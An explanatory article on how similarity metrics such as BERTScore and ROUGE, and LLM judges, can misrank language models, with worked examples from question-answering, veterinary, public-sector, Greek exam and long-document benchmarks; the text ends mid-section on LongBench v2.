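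Researchers had already used random answers to show that a metric can mislead. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) used questions from another Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. They found that an answer picked at random from the training data could get a higher ROUGE-L score than a purpose-built question-answering system. Their own system also outscored the human-written answers, although people who compared the two strongly preferred the human ones.

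In the June study, the random pairings also help explain the ranking:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Mean answer length (words) | BERTScore F1, raw (%) | Precision, raw (%) | Precision, rescaled (%) | Precision with random pairing, rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 11.9 | 86.59 | 86.70 | 27.1 | 14 |
| Falcon3-10B | 10.3 | 15.1 | 86.37 | 86.39 | 25.4 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 27.3 | 85.59 | 85.24 | 19.1 | 8.0 |
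| Granite3.1-8B | 8.2 | 32.4 | 85.34 | 84.83 | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 32.8 | 85.44 | 84.79 | 16.7 | 6.4 |

The models' ranking by precision runs from the shortest average answer to the longest, though the bottom two are nearly tied on both measures. The relationship is close to a straight line. Each extra word goes with a loss of about 0.09 points of raw precision, and all five averages lie within about 0.05 points of that line. This fits how the metric works, because words in an answer that have no counterpart in a short reference reply lower its precision.

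The quality of the answers can't easily explain the order, because the models keep the same order in the last column, where the answers are paired with the wrong questions and none can be better than another. Qwen2.5-7B leads Llama-3.1-8B by about 10 points on real pairings and about 7.6 on random ones, so roughly three-quarters of its lead does not depend on whether its answers fit the questions. The rest could come from better content, or from short answers more easily matching short replies almost word for word.

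Short answers would not score highest against every kind of reference. The February study used summaries as references, and every model had higher precision than recall, which suggests that the answers left out much of what the summaries contained. Gemma-2-9B had the second-best precision but the largest gap between precision and recall, and it came last on F1.

### Removing length by regression

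The June study expresses the gap between two models as Cohen's *d*. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains the version for paired data, which fits here because all the models answered the same questions. It is the average difference between the two models' scores on each question, divided by the standard deviation of those differences, which measures how much they vary from question to question.

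Qwen2.5-7B leads Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 1.91 points in raw precision, with a *d* of 0.63, so the standard deviation of the per-question differences must be about 3 points. If these differences follow a bell curve, Qwen2.5-7B scores higher on about 74% of the questions. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but Lakens warns that these thresholds are arbitrary.

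An effect size is more useful here than a significance test. With 11,528 questions, even a *d* of 0.09 is nearly ten standard errors from zero, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. But a *d* that small means one model scores higher on only about 54% of the questions.

The researchers then removed the effect of length in four steps:

1. They pooled all 57,640 answers from the five models, each with its word count and its score.
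2. They fitted one straight line that predicts the score from the word count.
3. They subtracted the predicted score from each actual score. What is left, the residual, is positive if an answer scored higher than its length would predict.
4. They calculated *d* between the models again, with residuals in place of scores.

In the table's averages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers are 20.9 words shorter than Llama-3.1-8B's. At 0.09 points a word, length alone predicts a lead of about 1.9 points. The actual lead is 1.91, so almost nothing remains after adjusting for length. The study fits its line to individual answers instead of averages, so its slope may differ somewhat, but the result is similar. For BERTScore precision, the largest *d* between any two models was 0.63 before the adjustment and 0.09 after it. For F1, it fell from 0.53 to 0.11.

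This shows that length can account for the ranking, but not that the models are equally good. If better models happened to write shorter answers, their higher scores would look like an effect of length, and subtracting the line would remove a real difference between the models. Length can be related to correctness. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct facts in model-written biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. The Reddit answers are far shorter, so this effect is probably small here.

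The researchers used one line for all the models because a separate line for each would make every model's average residual zero, erasing all differences between them. A middle course is to estimate the effect of length and each model's general level in the same regression. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Their regression has one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

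Before this correction, the win rate of a version of GPT-4 ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's ranking also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which is evidence that the correction removed more of the bias than of the real differences in quality. The June study had no human ratings to compare its results with.

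Even a regression with a term for each model can mislead if one model always writes short answers and another always writes long ones, because the data then contain no answers of similar length to compare. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes this point about AlpacaEval and suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a medical benchmark, estimates the effect of length on a third of its open-ended questions, reports scores with and without the adjustment, and keeps any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is.

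### Telling real answers from random ones, and telling models apart

*RECOM* measures how well a metric separates real answers from randomly paired ones (validity) and how well it separates models from one another (discriminative power). The paper uses Cohen's *d* for each and finds that no metric does both well.

Validity in this sense is a weaker requirement than measuring correctness. As the researchers point out, a metric has to beat the random floor to be useful, but doing so shows only that its scores depend on content. The answer that named the wrong Dutch footballer would score well above that floor.

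Cosine similarity was best at telling real answers from random pairings. In June the researchers calculated it with encoders trained to place related sentences close together and unrelated ones far apart. With one of them, real answers averaged about 29% and random pairings 4.7%, a *d* of about 2. (The February study's 99% came from a model without this training.) But the five models' averages were within 0.6 points of one another, and no gap between two models reached a *d* of 0.1. BERTScore precision separated real from random answers less well, with a *d* of about 0.8, but showed larger gaps between models, with a *d* of up to 0.63.

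The researchers suggest that the encoders' training causes this trade-off. If training gives all texts on a topic similar embeddings, five relevant answers to the same question will get almost the same score. BERTScore compares individual tokens, so it preserves more of the differences between answers. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing only the training.

Once the effect of length is removed, BERTScore separates the models about as weakly as cosine similarity does, so most of its apparent discriminative power was sensitivity to length. MoverScore, which compares two texts by how far the embeddings of one must move to match those of the other, is a partial exception. Its largest gap between models barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.34. That gap is not due to length, but it could come from another feature of style.

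It is also possible that the five models answer about equally well, as cosine similarity indicates. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because they have no independent ranking of the models. Testing whether a metric can tell good models from bad ones requires models that are known to differ in quality.

Ratings from three LLM judges were inconclusive. The judges rated answers to 1,000 of the questions from 1 to 5. Real answers averaged 4.1 to 4.6 for relevance to the question, and random ones averaged 1.2. Ratings of how well an answer reflected the replies barely differed between models, with a largest *d* of 0.10 to 0.16. Relevance ratings differed more, with a largest *d* of 0.40 to 0.57 depending on the judge, and were higher for models with longer answers. BERTScore precision and the judges' relevance ratings therefore rank the same answers in roughly opposite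 orders, and length is related to both.

### Scoring without an answer key

Reddit replies are opinions, jokes and anecdotes, and a popular reply can be wrong. A high score in either study means that an answer resembles what people wrote, not that it is correct. Mistral-7B outscored GPT-OSS-20B, which has more total parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B outscored the larger Falcon3-10B on BERTScore. But neither study establishes that the larger model gave more correct answers, so neither shows that a weaker model was ranked above a stronger one.

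Human ratings of answers to similar questions suggest that BERTScore is a poor guide to their quality. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate the correctness and informativeness of 1,386 answers by seven models to questions from Yahoo! Answers. Within each model's answers, the rank correlation between BERTScore and the ratings was between −0.10 and 0.26. The overall correlation was −0.24, lower than for any single model. This could be because the models people rated higher tended to get lower BERTScores. If so, ranking by BERTScore would put the models in the wrong order. On factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, the overall correlation was 0.56.

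Xian and colleagues also found that BERTScore fell as answers got longer. On the Yahoo! questions, LLM judges' scores rose with length, and more steeply than people's ratings did. Both tendencies also appeared in the June study.

Length also distorts scores on questions that have a single correct answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for predicting which of a model's answers are wrong, with answer length as a simple baseline. Length looked like a competitive predictor when word overlap or embedding similarity decided which answers counted as correct, but it came last when LLM judges decided. The judges agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, so the similarity metrics had probably marked many long answers wrong because of their length.

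## Veterinary, public-sector and school-exam questions: grading for correctness reorders the models

The two Reddit studies could not show whether BERTScore had ranked the models wrongly, because nobody had marked the answers right or wrong. Three benchmarks from 2026 come closer, because each scores the same texts with both BERTScore and a language model told to grade correctness. *PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) uses pet owners' questions about dogs and cats, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from the German public sector, and *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) uses Greek entrance exams.

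In each benchmark, some models changed rank when the grader changed. But language models also produced the correctness grades, and the three teams varied widely in how much they checked those grades against human judgment.

### Scoring claims instead of tokens

*PETQA* and *MÖVE* measure correctness by claims, which are short statements that can be true or false on their own, such as "the dog has an ear infection". A judge model lists the claims in the answer and in the reference, then checks each list against the other text. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports, and F1 combines the two as in BERTScore. Unlike in BERTScore, each claim is either supported or not, so a wrong diagnosis gets no credit for appearing in the same kinds of sentences as the right one.

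Suppose a vet's reference answer is "The dog probably has an ear infection and needs antibiotic drops." It makes two claims. Three invented answers show how the score behaves:

- "The dog probably has an ear injury and needs antibiotic drops" changes one word. The reference supports only one of its two claims, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Its word-overlap F1 is 0.91, and BERTScore would rate it highly too.
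- "Thank you for your question, and I'm sorry to hear about your dog. This sounds like an infected ear, which vets usually treat with antibiotic drops" makes the same two claims as the reference, so its F1 is 1. The greeting says nothing about the illness and costs nothing here, whereas in BERTScore its words would lower precision.
- A third answer makes both claims and adds that the ear should stay dry and that floppy-eared dogs often get such infections. It has four claims, two of them unsupported, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, even if both additions are true.

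A claim-based score can therefore ignore padding, but it still penalises extra information, even if it is correct, because the score measures agreement with the reference, as BERTScore does.

### Smaller siblings ahead on BERTScore

Kim and colleagues took their questions from Naver Knowledge iN, a South Korean question-and-answer site, and used the replies of verified vets as references. The test set has 2,000 text-only questions and 2,000 with a photo. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims, and the team called the resulting F1 "factuality". GPT-4o separately rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the vet's reply.

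Four families of open models came in two sizes. On the text-only questions, their scores changed as follows from the smaller model to the larger:

| Family (billions of parameters) | ROUGE | BERTScore | Factuality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8 → 32) | 0.271 → 0.258 | 0.737 → 0.730 | 0.499 → 0.513 | 3.96 → 4.87 |
| Qwen3 (8 → 32) | 0.294 → 0.282 | 0.746 → 0.742 | 0.514 → 0.530 | 3.75 → 4.43 |
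| Gemma-3 (12 → 27) | 0.287 → 0.280 | 0.740 → 0.737 | 0.510 → 0.519 | 4.56 → 4.87 |
| Gemma-2 (9 → 27) | 0.288 → 0.275 | 0.733 → 0.716 | 0.518 → 0.489 | 4.18 → 4.55 |

In the first three families, the smaller model leads on BERTScore but trails on factuality. In Gemma-2, the smaller model leads on both. On questions with photos, Qwen3-VL-8B again scored higher than the larger Qwen3-VL model on BERTScore (0.721 to 0.712) but lower on factuality (0.461 to 0.489), while Gemma-3-27B beat Gemma-3-12B on all four measures. Kim and colleagues concluded that factuality and helpfulness generally rose with model size within a family, but that ROUGE and BERTScore had no consistent relationship with size.

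The gaps between models in the same family are small, and they change with the language. When the team reran the models on an English version of the test set, translated by GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher than the 8B model on BERTScore, by 0.717 to 0.716. Gemma-2's factuality now rose with size, and Gemma-3's fell. Qwen3 was the only family in which the smaller model scored higher on BERTScore and lower on factuality in both languages, and its factuality gap in English was just 0.003. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single pair. In the eight comparisons on text-only questions, four in each language, the smaller model led on BERTScore seven times and the larger one led on factuality six times.

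The gap is wider across model families. In the Korean text-only test, HCX-SEED-Text-1.5B, the smallest model in the study, tied with GPT-4.1 for third place on BERTScore with 0.743, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.738. On factuality, GPT-4.1 came first of the 18 models with 0.569, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.550, and HCX-SEED came second to last with 0.483. Naver developed HCX-SEED and runs the site the questions came from, so the model may have learned the style of the site's replies.

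BERTScore could miss differences like these because a correct diagnosis raised the score so little. Kim and colleagues sorted Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to diagnosis questions by whether they gave a diagnosis that at least partly matched the vet's. The 510 matching answers had an average BERTScore of 0.744, and the other 184 averaged 0.739. If the gap between right and wrong answers is also roughly 0.005 in the reversal condition, a model that gets the diagnosis right 20 percentage points more often would gain only about 0.001. The sorting was loose because it accepted partial matches between diagnosis names, and an answer can name the right diagnosis but give bad advice. Still, the same two groups differed by 0.036 in factuality.

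### What the larger models added

Splitting factuality into recall and precision complicates the case against BERTScore. In all four families, the larger model had higher recall but lower precision. Qwen3-VL's recall rose from 0.562 to 0.659, while its precision fell from 0.503 to 0.460. The larger models covered more of what the vets wrote, but a bigger share of their claims had no support in the vets' replies. Longer answers would produce this pattern and would also lower BERTScore's precision.

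The choice of the more correct model in each family therefore depends on how much unsupported claims should count. The larger model has the higher F1 in three of the four families. The exception is Gemma-2, whose larger model lost 0.058 in precision and gained only 0.012 in recall. The smaller model has the higher precision in all four families, which matches BERTScore's order. BERTScore underrates the larger models if their extra claims are true and useful, but its order is partly right if those claims are mistakes.

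Helpfulness ratings rose with model size in every family, but they don't establish which model is more correct, because the judge had no reference to check the claims against. LLM judges also tended to give longer answers higher marks on the Reddit and Yahoo! questions.

Human checks give the factuality grades limited support. Gemini 2.5 Flash's factuality scores correlated with human scores at 0.41, and GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings did so at 0.23. Random grading errors mostly cancel out over 2,000 answers, but a consistent preference for one style would not. Even a weak preference could create the factuality gaps of 0.009 to 0.016 between sibling models. The gap of 0.067 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and HCX-SEED is harder to explain that way.

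The references also contain mistakes. A veterinary expert on the team reviewed 100 of the vets' replies and judged 85 correct. The mistakes seem to matter little for the rankings. When Kim and colleagues ranked the models on all 100 replies and then on only the correct ones, the two factuality rankings correlated at 0.94 and the two BERTScore rankings at 0.97.

### Learning the style of the reference

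The clearest reversal in *PETQA* came after Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 14 open models on the vets' replies to other questions. On the text-only questions, BERTScore rose for all 14 models, but factuality fell for 11 and helpfulness fell for all 14.

All 14 fine-tuned models now had higher BERTScores than the four closed models from OpenAI and Google. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.759 and 0.780, and the best closed model scored 0.746. On factuality, however, every fine-tuned model scored lower than every closed one. The best fine-tuned model got 0.524, and the worst closed model got 0.541.

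The team read 100 of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers to photo questions and found that they were shorter, more generic and more cautious after training. The trained model's answers resembled the vets' replies more closely on the surface but explained and covered less. The shift in style was large enough to outweigh the loss of content. It happened within the same models, so differences between developers or architectures cannot explain it.

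### Long summaries near the top of the ranking

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci and colleagues tested 39 models, from about 1 billion to 675 billion parameters, on several tasks. Length caused the largest disagreements, which appeared when the models summarised EU laws, Swiss court rulings and German government documents. GPT-4o mini scored each summary for factual correctness by comparing its claims with those in the document's reference summary.

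Mistral Large 3 came first on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore. GPT-OSS 120B, a larger version of the model in the February Reddit study, came second on factual correctness and 29th on BERTScore.

To explain these gaps, Dalerci and colleagues divided the length of each model's summaries by the length of the references. Across the models, this ratio had a rank correlation of −0.37 with BERTScore and about 0 with factual correctness. Unmatched words lowered BERTScore's precision, as on the Reddit questions, but the judge extracted about as many claims from long summaries as from short ones, so the filler was gone before scoring. The correlation with BERTScore is only moderate, much weaker than in *RECOM*, where the five models fell nearly on a straight line, so length was one of several influences on BERTScore.

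Whether BERTScore should penalize these models for length depends on what the ranking is for. A summary three times as long as it should be is worse, even if all its claims are correct. Dalerci and colleagues average both metrics with two others so that their overall score reflects content as well as length. That score ranks Mistral Large 3 first and GPT-OSS 120B ninth. But wordiness doesn't make an answer to a factual question incorrect, so the length penalty is an error if people read the ranking as a measure of correctness.

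According to Dalerci and colleagues, the disagreement affected only six of the 39 models, and these produced summaries averaging more than three times the length of the references. The other 33 ranked consistently on both metrics. In *LongVQUBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about video quality, BERTScore trends were likewise consistent with GPT-5's grades for the relevance and completeness of open-ended answers.

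Some of the agreement in *MÖVE* was probably easy to achieve, because the models differed so much in ability. Smollm 1.7B wrote only 39.6% of its summaries in German, and two other small models wrote less than half of theirs in German, although the documents and instructions were all in that language. Almost any metric would place such models near the bottom. But the six exceptions include the two models with the highest factual correctness, so someone who used BERTScore to find the most accurate model would have passed over both.

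Prompt wording also affected BERTScore more than it affected factual correctness, relative to the gap between the best and worst models. Fifteen of the models summarised 850 EU laws under three prompts, ranging from a generic instruction to a request for four named sections like those in the references. From the least to the most specific prompt, the average BERTScore rose by 0.028, almost a quarter of the gap between models. Factual correctness rose by 0.027, only 6% of the gap. Some models moved by as many as ten places on BERTScore when the prompt changed. A model's BERTScore ranking may therefore depend on how well the prompt describes the format of the references.

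*MÖVE* also includes question answering, but those results cannot show whether BERTScore gives lower scores to good, wordy models, because the wordiest models did badly on every metric. One of these models gave answers that averaged 52 times the length of the references. The overall question-answering score excludes BERTScore, yet its rank correlation with parameter count was only 0.45, so removing BERTScore from a ranking does not guarantee a strong correlation with model size.

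Dalerci and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's grades with those of two other language models, not with human marks. The three judges agreed on summaries less closely than researchers conventionally require, but all three gave Mistral Large 3's summaries the highest scores for factual correctness. Mistral Large 3 was one of the judges, though the team found no significant sign that the judges favoured their own output.

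### Two models of the same size

Kyriazi and colleagues tested four models on Greek exams for selective state schools and for university entrance. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and KriKri-8B, can be compared at equal size, because KriKri-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained further on Greek. The other two, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-32B, are larger.

For the open-ended questions, they used BERTScore and an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B. The judge compared each answer with a model solution and gave it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The exams also contain closed questions, mostly multiple choice and true or false, which the researchers scored by exact option matching. All figures are percentages:

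| Model | School exams: BERTScore | School exams: judge | School exams: closed | University exams: BERTScore | University exams: judge | University exams: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.29 | 84.21 | 62.25 | 63.86 | 75.49 | 66.06 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.36 | 83.46 | 67.90 | 66.88 | 74.01 | 72.54 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.31 | 69.93 | 47.10 | 64.77 | 59.33 | 56.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.11 | 45.48 | 43.89 | 65.68 | 30.81 | 49.48 |

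On the school exams, BERTScore and the judge ranked the four models in the same order. On the university exams, the judge ranked Qwen3-32B first, but BERTScore ranked it last. BERTScore also ranked Llama-3.1-8B above KriKri-8B, although the judge gave KriKri-8B nearly twice as many marks. If the judge is right, BERTScore misranked two models of the same size, since both have 8 billion parameters.

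All the BERTScore averages fell between about 64% and 71%. On the university exams, the best and worst models were 3 points apart by BERTScore and 45 points apart by the judge's scores. Kyriazi and colleagues say BERTScore over-reports Llama-3.1-8B's performance, because it gave 65.68% where the judge gave 30.81%. Comparing those two scores directly means little, because BERTScore is not a percentage of correct answers, but its narrow range makes it easier for a weaker model to outrank a stronger one.

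A few subjects caused the reversals. Qwen3-32B fell behind Llama-3.1-8B on BERTScore almost entirely because of Latin, Ancient Greek and biology. In each of these, the judge gave Qwen3-32B at least 1.8 times as many marks as Llama-3.1-8B. Without Latin, KriKri-8B would have led Llama-3.1-8B on BERTScore by about 0.3 points instead of trailing it. One possible reason is that language questions can have very short solutions. In one Ancient Greek question, the model has to identify the word a pronoun refers to, so any explanation it adds has little to match in the solution.

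BERTScore can give a wrong answer an above-average score, as one maths question shows. Two children have 27 sweets between them, and one gives some to the other. The question asks how many each had at the start. The correct answer is 6 and 21, but Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 and 15, which is how many they have afterwards. Both numbers appear in the working of the reference solution, and the answer got a BERTScore of 0.71, above the model's average of 0.66 for maths in the school exams.

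The judge gave that answer 0, but wrongly explained that the numbers met none of the problem's conditions. They add up to 27 and differ by three, as the sweets do after the exchange. Kyriazi and colleagues also found that the judge was sometimes lenient, giving Gemma-4-26B a quarter of the marks for a wrong answer to the pronoun question. They found this by reading examples and report no measure of how often the judge agreed with human examiners. The judge comes from the same family as one of the models it graded, though it gave Qwen3-32B slightly more marks than Gemma-4-26B on both exams.

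### What the closed questions add

The closed questions need no judge, so they offer a separate check. On both exams, Gemma-4-26B ranks first on these questions, followed by Qwen3-32B, KriKri-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This order is closer to the judge's than to BERTScore's. It differs from the judge's only in that the top two models are swapped, while on the university exams BERTScore reverses three of the six pairs of models.

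A program also checked answers to questions that ask for a single word or short phrase, and these gave the same order as the closed questions on both exams. There were only 57 such questions in the school exams and 41 in the university exams. But three kinds of grading all place Qwen3-32B above KriKri-8B and KriKri-8B above Llama-3.1-8B, so BERTScore's order on the university exams is very probably wrong for those pairs. Memorised exam papers are unlikely to explain the agreement, because the judge and the closed questions each kept the same order on 222 university-exam questions from 2026 that the researchers withheld from the public dataset.

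KriKri-8B led the other 8-billion-parameter model by only 7 points on the closed university questions, compared with 29 points under the judge. Guessing would narrow the gap on closed questions, especially true-or-false ones. The judge may also have widened the gap, because its instructions for Greek-language questions counted spelling, grammar and vocabulary as well as content, and these are likely strengths of a model with extra training in Greek. Better Greek can't be the whole explanation, because KriKri-8B also led by 61% to 19% on open-ended maths in the university exams, where language quality matters less.

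KriKri-8B beat both larger models in some subjects. On the closed Greek-language questions in the university exams, it got 29 out of 30 right, while the two larger models got 26 each. In history, it led them on both the closed and the open-ended university questions. On the open-ended Greek-language questions in the school exams, the judge ranked it first with 77.54%, ahead of Gemma-4-26B with 75.90%, while BERTScore ranked it last. With only 61 of those questions, the order at the top could be due to chance. But KriKri-8B had extra training in Greek, so it could plausibly beat larger models here, and a grader that always ranked the larger model higher would hide that.

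The open and closed questions are different questions, which weakens the comparison between formats. In the school exams, Qwen3-32B scored 89% on open-ended maths questions and 52% on closed ones. Kyriazi and colleagues suggest that larger models may reason correctly but struggle to turn the result into the required option. The closed questions may also have been harder, or the judge too generous. Separating these explanations would require asking the same questions in both formats.

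## Long-document benchmarks: an 8-billion-parameter model above a 70-billion one

Long-document benchmarks test whether a model can use an input the length of a novel. In 2024 the usual upper limit was 128,000 tokens (128K). Many of these benchmarks average scores from multiple choice, free text and simple retrieval into one number, which makes the effect of the answer format even harder to isolate than in the Greek exams.

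*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reported the scores of eleven models at 128K tokens on two established benchmarks, RULER and ∞Bench. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B on both, by 81.3 to 75.8 on RULER and by 46.7 to 43.7 on ∞Bench. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro had the highest average on ∞Bench but scored 65.3 on RULER, also below the 8B model.

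Gao and colleagues called these results unintuitive and blamed the benchmarks' narrow range of tasks and noisy metrics. They took this criticism from the developers of HELMET, a newer benchmark that three of the four researchers had also worked on. The scores for individual tasks support the complaint about narrow tasks, but for the two Llama models they give little support to the complaint about metrics.

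### One retrieval task decides the average

∞Bench grades summaries with ROUGE and short free-text answers by word overlap. On the other tasks it checks for the correct option, name or number. Gao and colleagues reported nine tasks:

| ∞Bench task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice about a novel | 67.2 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Free-text questions about a novel | 15.5 | 23.3 | 26.0 | 27.7 |
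| Summary of a novel | 26.7 | 31.3 | 21.5 | 29.0 |
| Name the hidden speaker in a script | 23.0 | 18.0 | 51.0 | 97.5 |
| Long calculation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a number in a list, such as the largest | 33.1 | 43.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 |
| Find a number hidden in filler text | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Find a passkey hidden in filler text | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Look up the value for a key | 55.0 | 2.6 | 99.8 | 70.4 |
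| Average | 46.7 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

The 70B model leads on five tasks, including both scored by word overlap, and ties on two. The 8B model leads on only two. One is naming the speaker, on which nine of the eleven models scored 23% or less. The other is key-value lookup, in which the model has to return the value for one key from a long list of random key-value pairs. The 8B model leads on that task by 52.4 points.

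The lookup task alone reverses the ranking. The 8B model's 52.4-point lead on it contributes 5.8 points to the difference between the nine-task averages, while the 70B model's net lead on the other eight tasks offsets only 2.9. Without the lookup, the 70B model leads by 48.9 to 45.6.

The lookup task also determines the result of another comparison in the paper. Gao and colleagues reported that ProLong-8B, a model they had trained, had the best ∞Bench average of any model of about its size, with 48.0 to Llama-3.1-8B's 46.7. But ProLong scored 92.8 on the lookup task, and its average over the other eight tasks is 42.4, three points below Llama-3.1-8B's.

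This is a size reversal, but the lookup score itself looks valid. The answer is a random string that a model either returns or doesn't, so style and length shouldn't matter much, and the smaller model returned the right string far more often. The average is misleading when read as a measure of how well a model understands long documents. A plain average weights every task equally, but a task whose scores range from 0 to 100 affects the ranking much more than one whose scores all lie between 20 and 31.

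### RULER has no similarity metric to blame

RULER (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is even further from the cases in the previous sections. Its 13 tasks use generated text. In some, the model must find the number in a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" hidden in a long text. In another, a value is assigned to a variable and copied from variable to variable at scattered points in the text, and the model must list every variable that holds it. In others, the model must find the most common words in a long list, or answer a question using a paragraph placed among many irrelevant ones.

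A program then checks whether the expected strings appear in the output, so extra words don't lower the score and a similar-looking number gets no partial credit. The length penalty that lowered BERTScore on the Reddit questions therefore cannot explain why the 70B model came second.

A more likely explanation is that the 70B model really did get worse near the limit of its input. When RULER's developers tested it, it scored 94.8 at 32K, 88.4 at 64K and 66.6 at 128K. On HELMET's key-value lookup, which is much like the one in ∞Bench, Gao and colleagues recorded 100 for the 70B model and 99.4 for the 8B at 32K and 64K, so the larger model could do the task at half the length. It could also find a single number in filler text at 128K, which suggests that the difficulty came from combining a very long input with thousands of similar-looking entries. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and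 the lists in HELMET and ∞Bench are not identical.

Gemini-1.5-Pro's low score needs a different explanation. Hsieh and colleagues found that it outperformed every other model by a large margin, and they reported a score of 94.4 at 128K, compared with 65.3 from Gao's team. A 29-point difference on the same benchmark has to come from the set-up or a change in the model. The prompt is one possible cause. Hsieh's team ended each prompt with the opening words of an answer, to stop models from refusing or explaining instead of answering. A string check gives a refusal 0, the same as a wrong number, so a model that often refuses will appear unable to read long texts.

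In their experiments with RULER, Hsieh and colleagues found that larger models tended to handle long inputs better, so the benchmark doesn't generally rank small models first either.

### Where ROUGE does distort the order

The summary scores are a better example of a faulty metric, though the comparison between the two Llama models does not show it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.7 for its summaries of novels and GPT-4o mini scored 24.8, while GPT-4o scored 21.5, the fourth-lowest score above zero among the eleven models. Yet on multiple-choice questions about novels, GPT-4o got 86.5% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 67.2%. ROUGE probably mismeasured the quality of the summaries, although a model can be good at answering questions about a book and bad at summarising it.

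ROUGE-L, a common version of the metric, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference summary is "The gardener kills the duke." The summary "The duke kills the gardener" reverses the killer and the victim but shares the series "the … kills the", three of the five words in each sentence, so its F1 is 0.60. "The nobleman dies at the hands of his groundskeeper" is correct but shares only "the … the", so its F1 is 2 × 2/(5 + 9), or 0.29. A real summary of a novel has hundreds of words, and many of those it shares with the reference will be names and function words that any summary of that book would contain.

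Free-text questions have a similar problem. Every model in the study scored below 28 on them, even those that got more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions right. ProLong-8B beat GPT-4o mini 22.0 to 19.1 on the free-text questions but lost 65.1 to 78.2 on multiple choice. As in the Greek exams, the two tasks use different questions, so either the format or the questions could explain the reversal.

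HELMET's developers kept free-text answers but changed how they are graded. According to Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and gives a score from 0 to 3. This is close to answer matching, in which a language model decides whether an answer means the same as the reference. For summaries, HELMET uses claim-based recall and precision much like those in *PETQA* and *MÖVE*, except that its precision counts the summary's sentences instead of its claims.

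In the example, the reference contains one claim, that the gardener killed the duke. The backwards summary gets 0 for both recall and precision, and the paraphrase gets 1 for both.

When GPT-4o is one of the models tested, it also grades its own summaries, and it may give higher scores to text like its own. The best way to check for this is to compare its grades with human judgement. According to Gao and colleagues, HELMET's developers did so and found that the model-based grades agreed with human judgement significantly better than the traditional metrics did.

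Gao and colleagues also report that HELMET's results match people's impressions of the models better than other long-document benchmarks do. The new grader can't be the only reason, because HELMET also has a wider range of tasks, several of which need no judge. In one, a model sorts a shuffled list of documents by relevance to a query, and a formula scores the order. Llama-3.1-70B beat the 8B model on this task by 49.2 to 37.0, so adding tasks like it would have helped the larger model however the summaries were graded.

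Calling a ranking implausible because a small model leads it is also somewhat circular. The implausible result was probably correct, at least for the lookup task. 100-LongBench, a later benchmark discussed in another section below, explicitly uses model size as a check.

The summary that gets the murder backwards would also score high under BERTScore, though the paraphrase would do better than it does under ROUGE. BERTScore's 510-token limit would also be a problem for long summaries. But neither RULER nor ∞Bench uses BERTScore, so their rankings don't show how often it fails, and the reversal on the key-value lookup is unrelated to similarity metrics.

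### LongBench v2 moves to multiple choice

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) chose the other fix, multiple-choice questions, for *LongBench v2*. They considered F1 and ROUGE unreliable, and objected that LLM judges can be expensive and biased. All 503 questions in the benchmark have four options, and they cover texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, financial reports, code repositories and records of long conversations.

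The questions were written as multiple choice rather than converted from open-ended ones. The team hired 97 people to write questions about documents they had read or used themselves. Three language models then tried each question, and if all three got it right, the writer had to make it harder. A human expert tried it next, and sent it back if the answer took less than three minutes to find. The researchers checked a sample of 70 finished questions and judged 68 completely correct. The experts got 53.7% right within 15 minutes per question.

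Bai and colleagues describe the effect of model size on the scores as striking. They name the first three pairs in this table as examples, but not the fourth:

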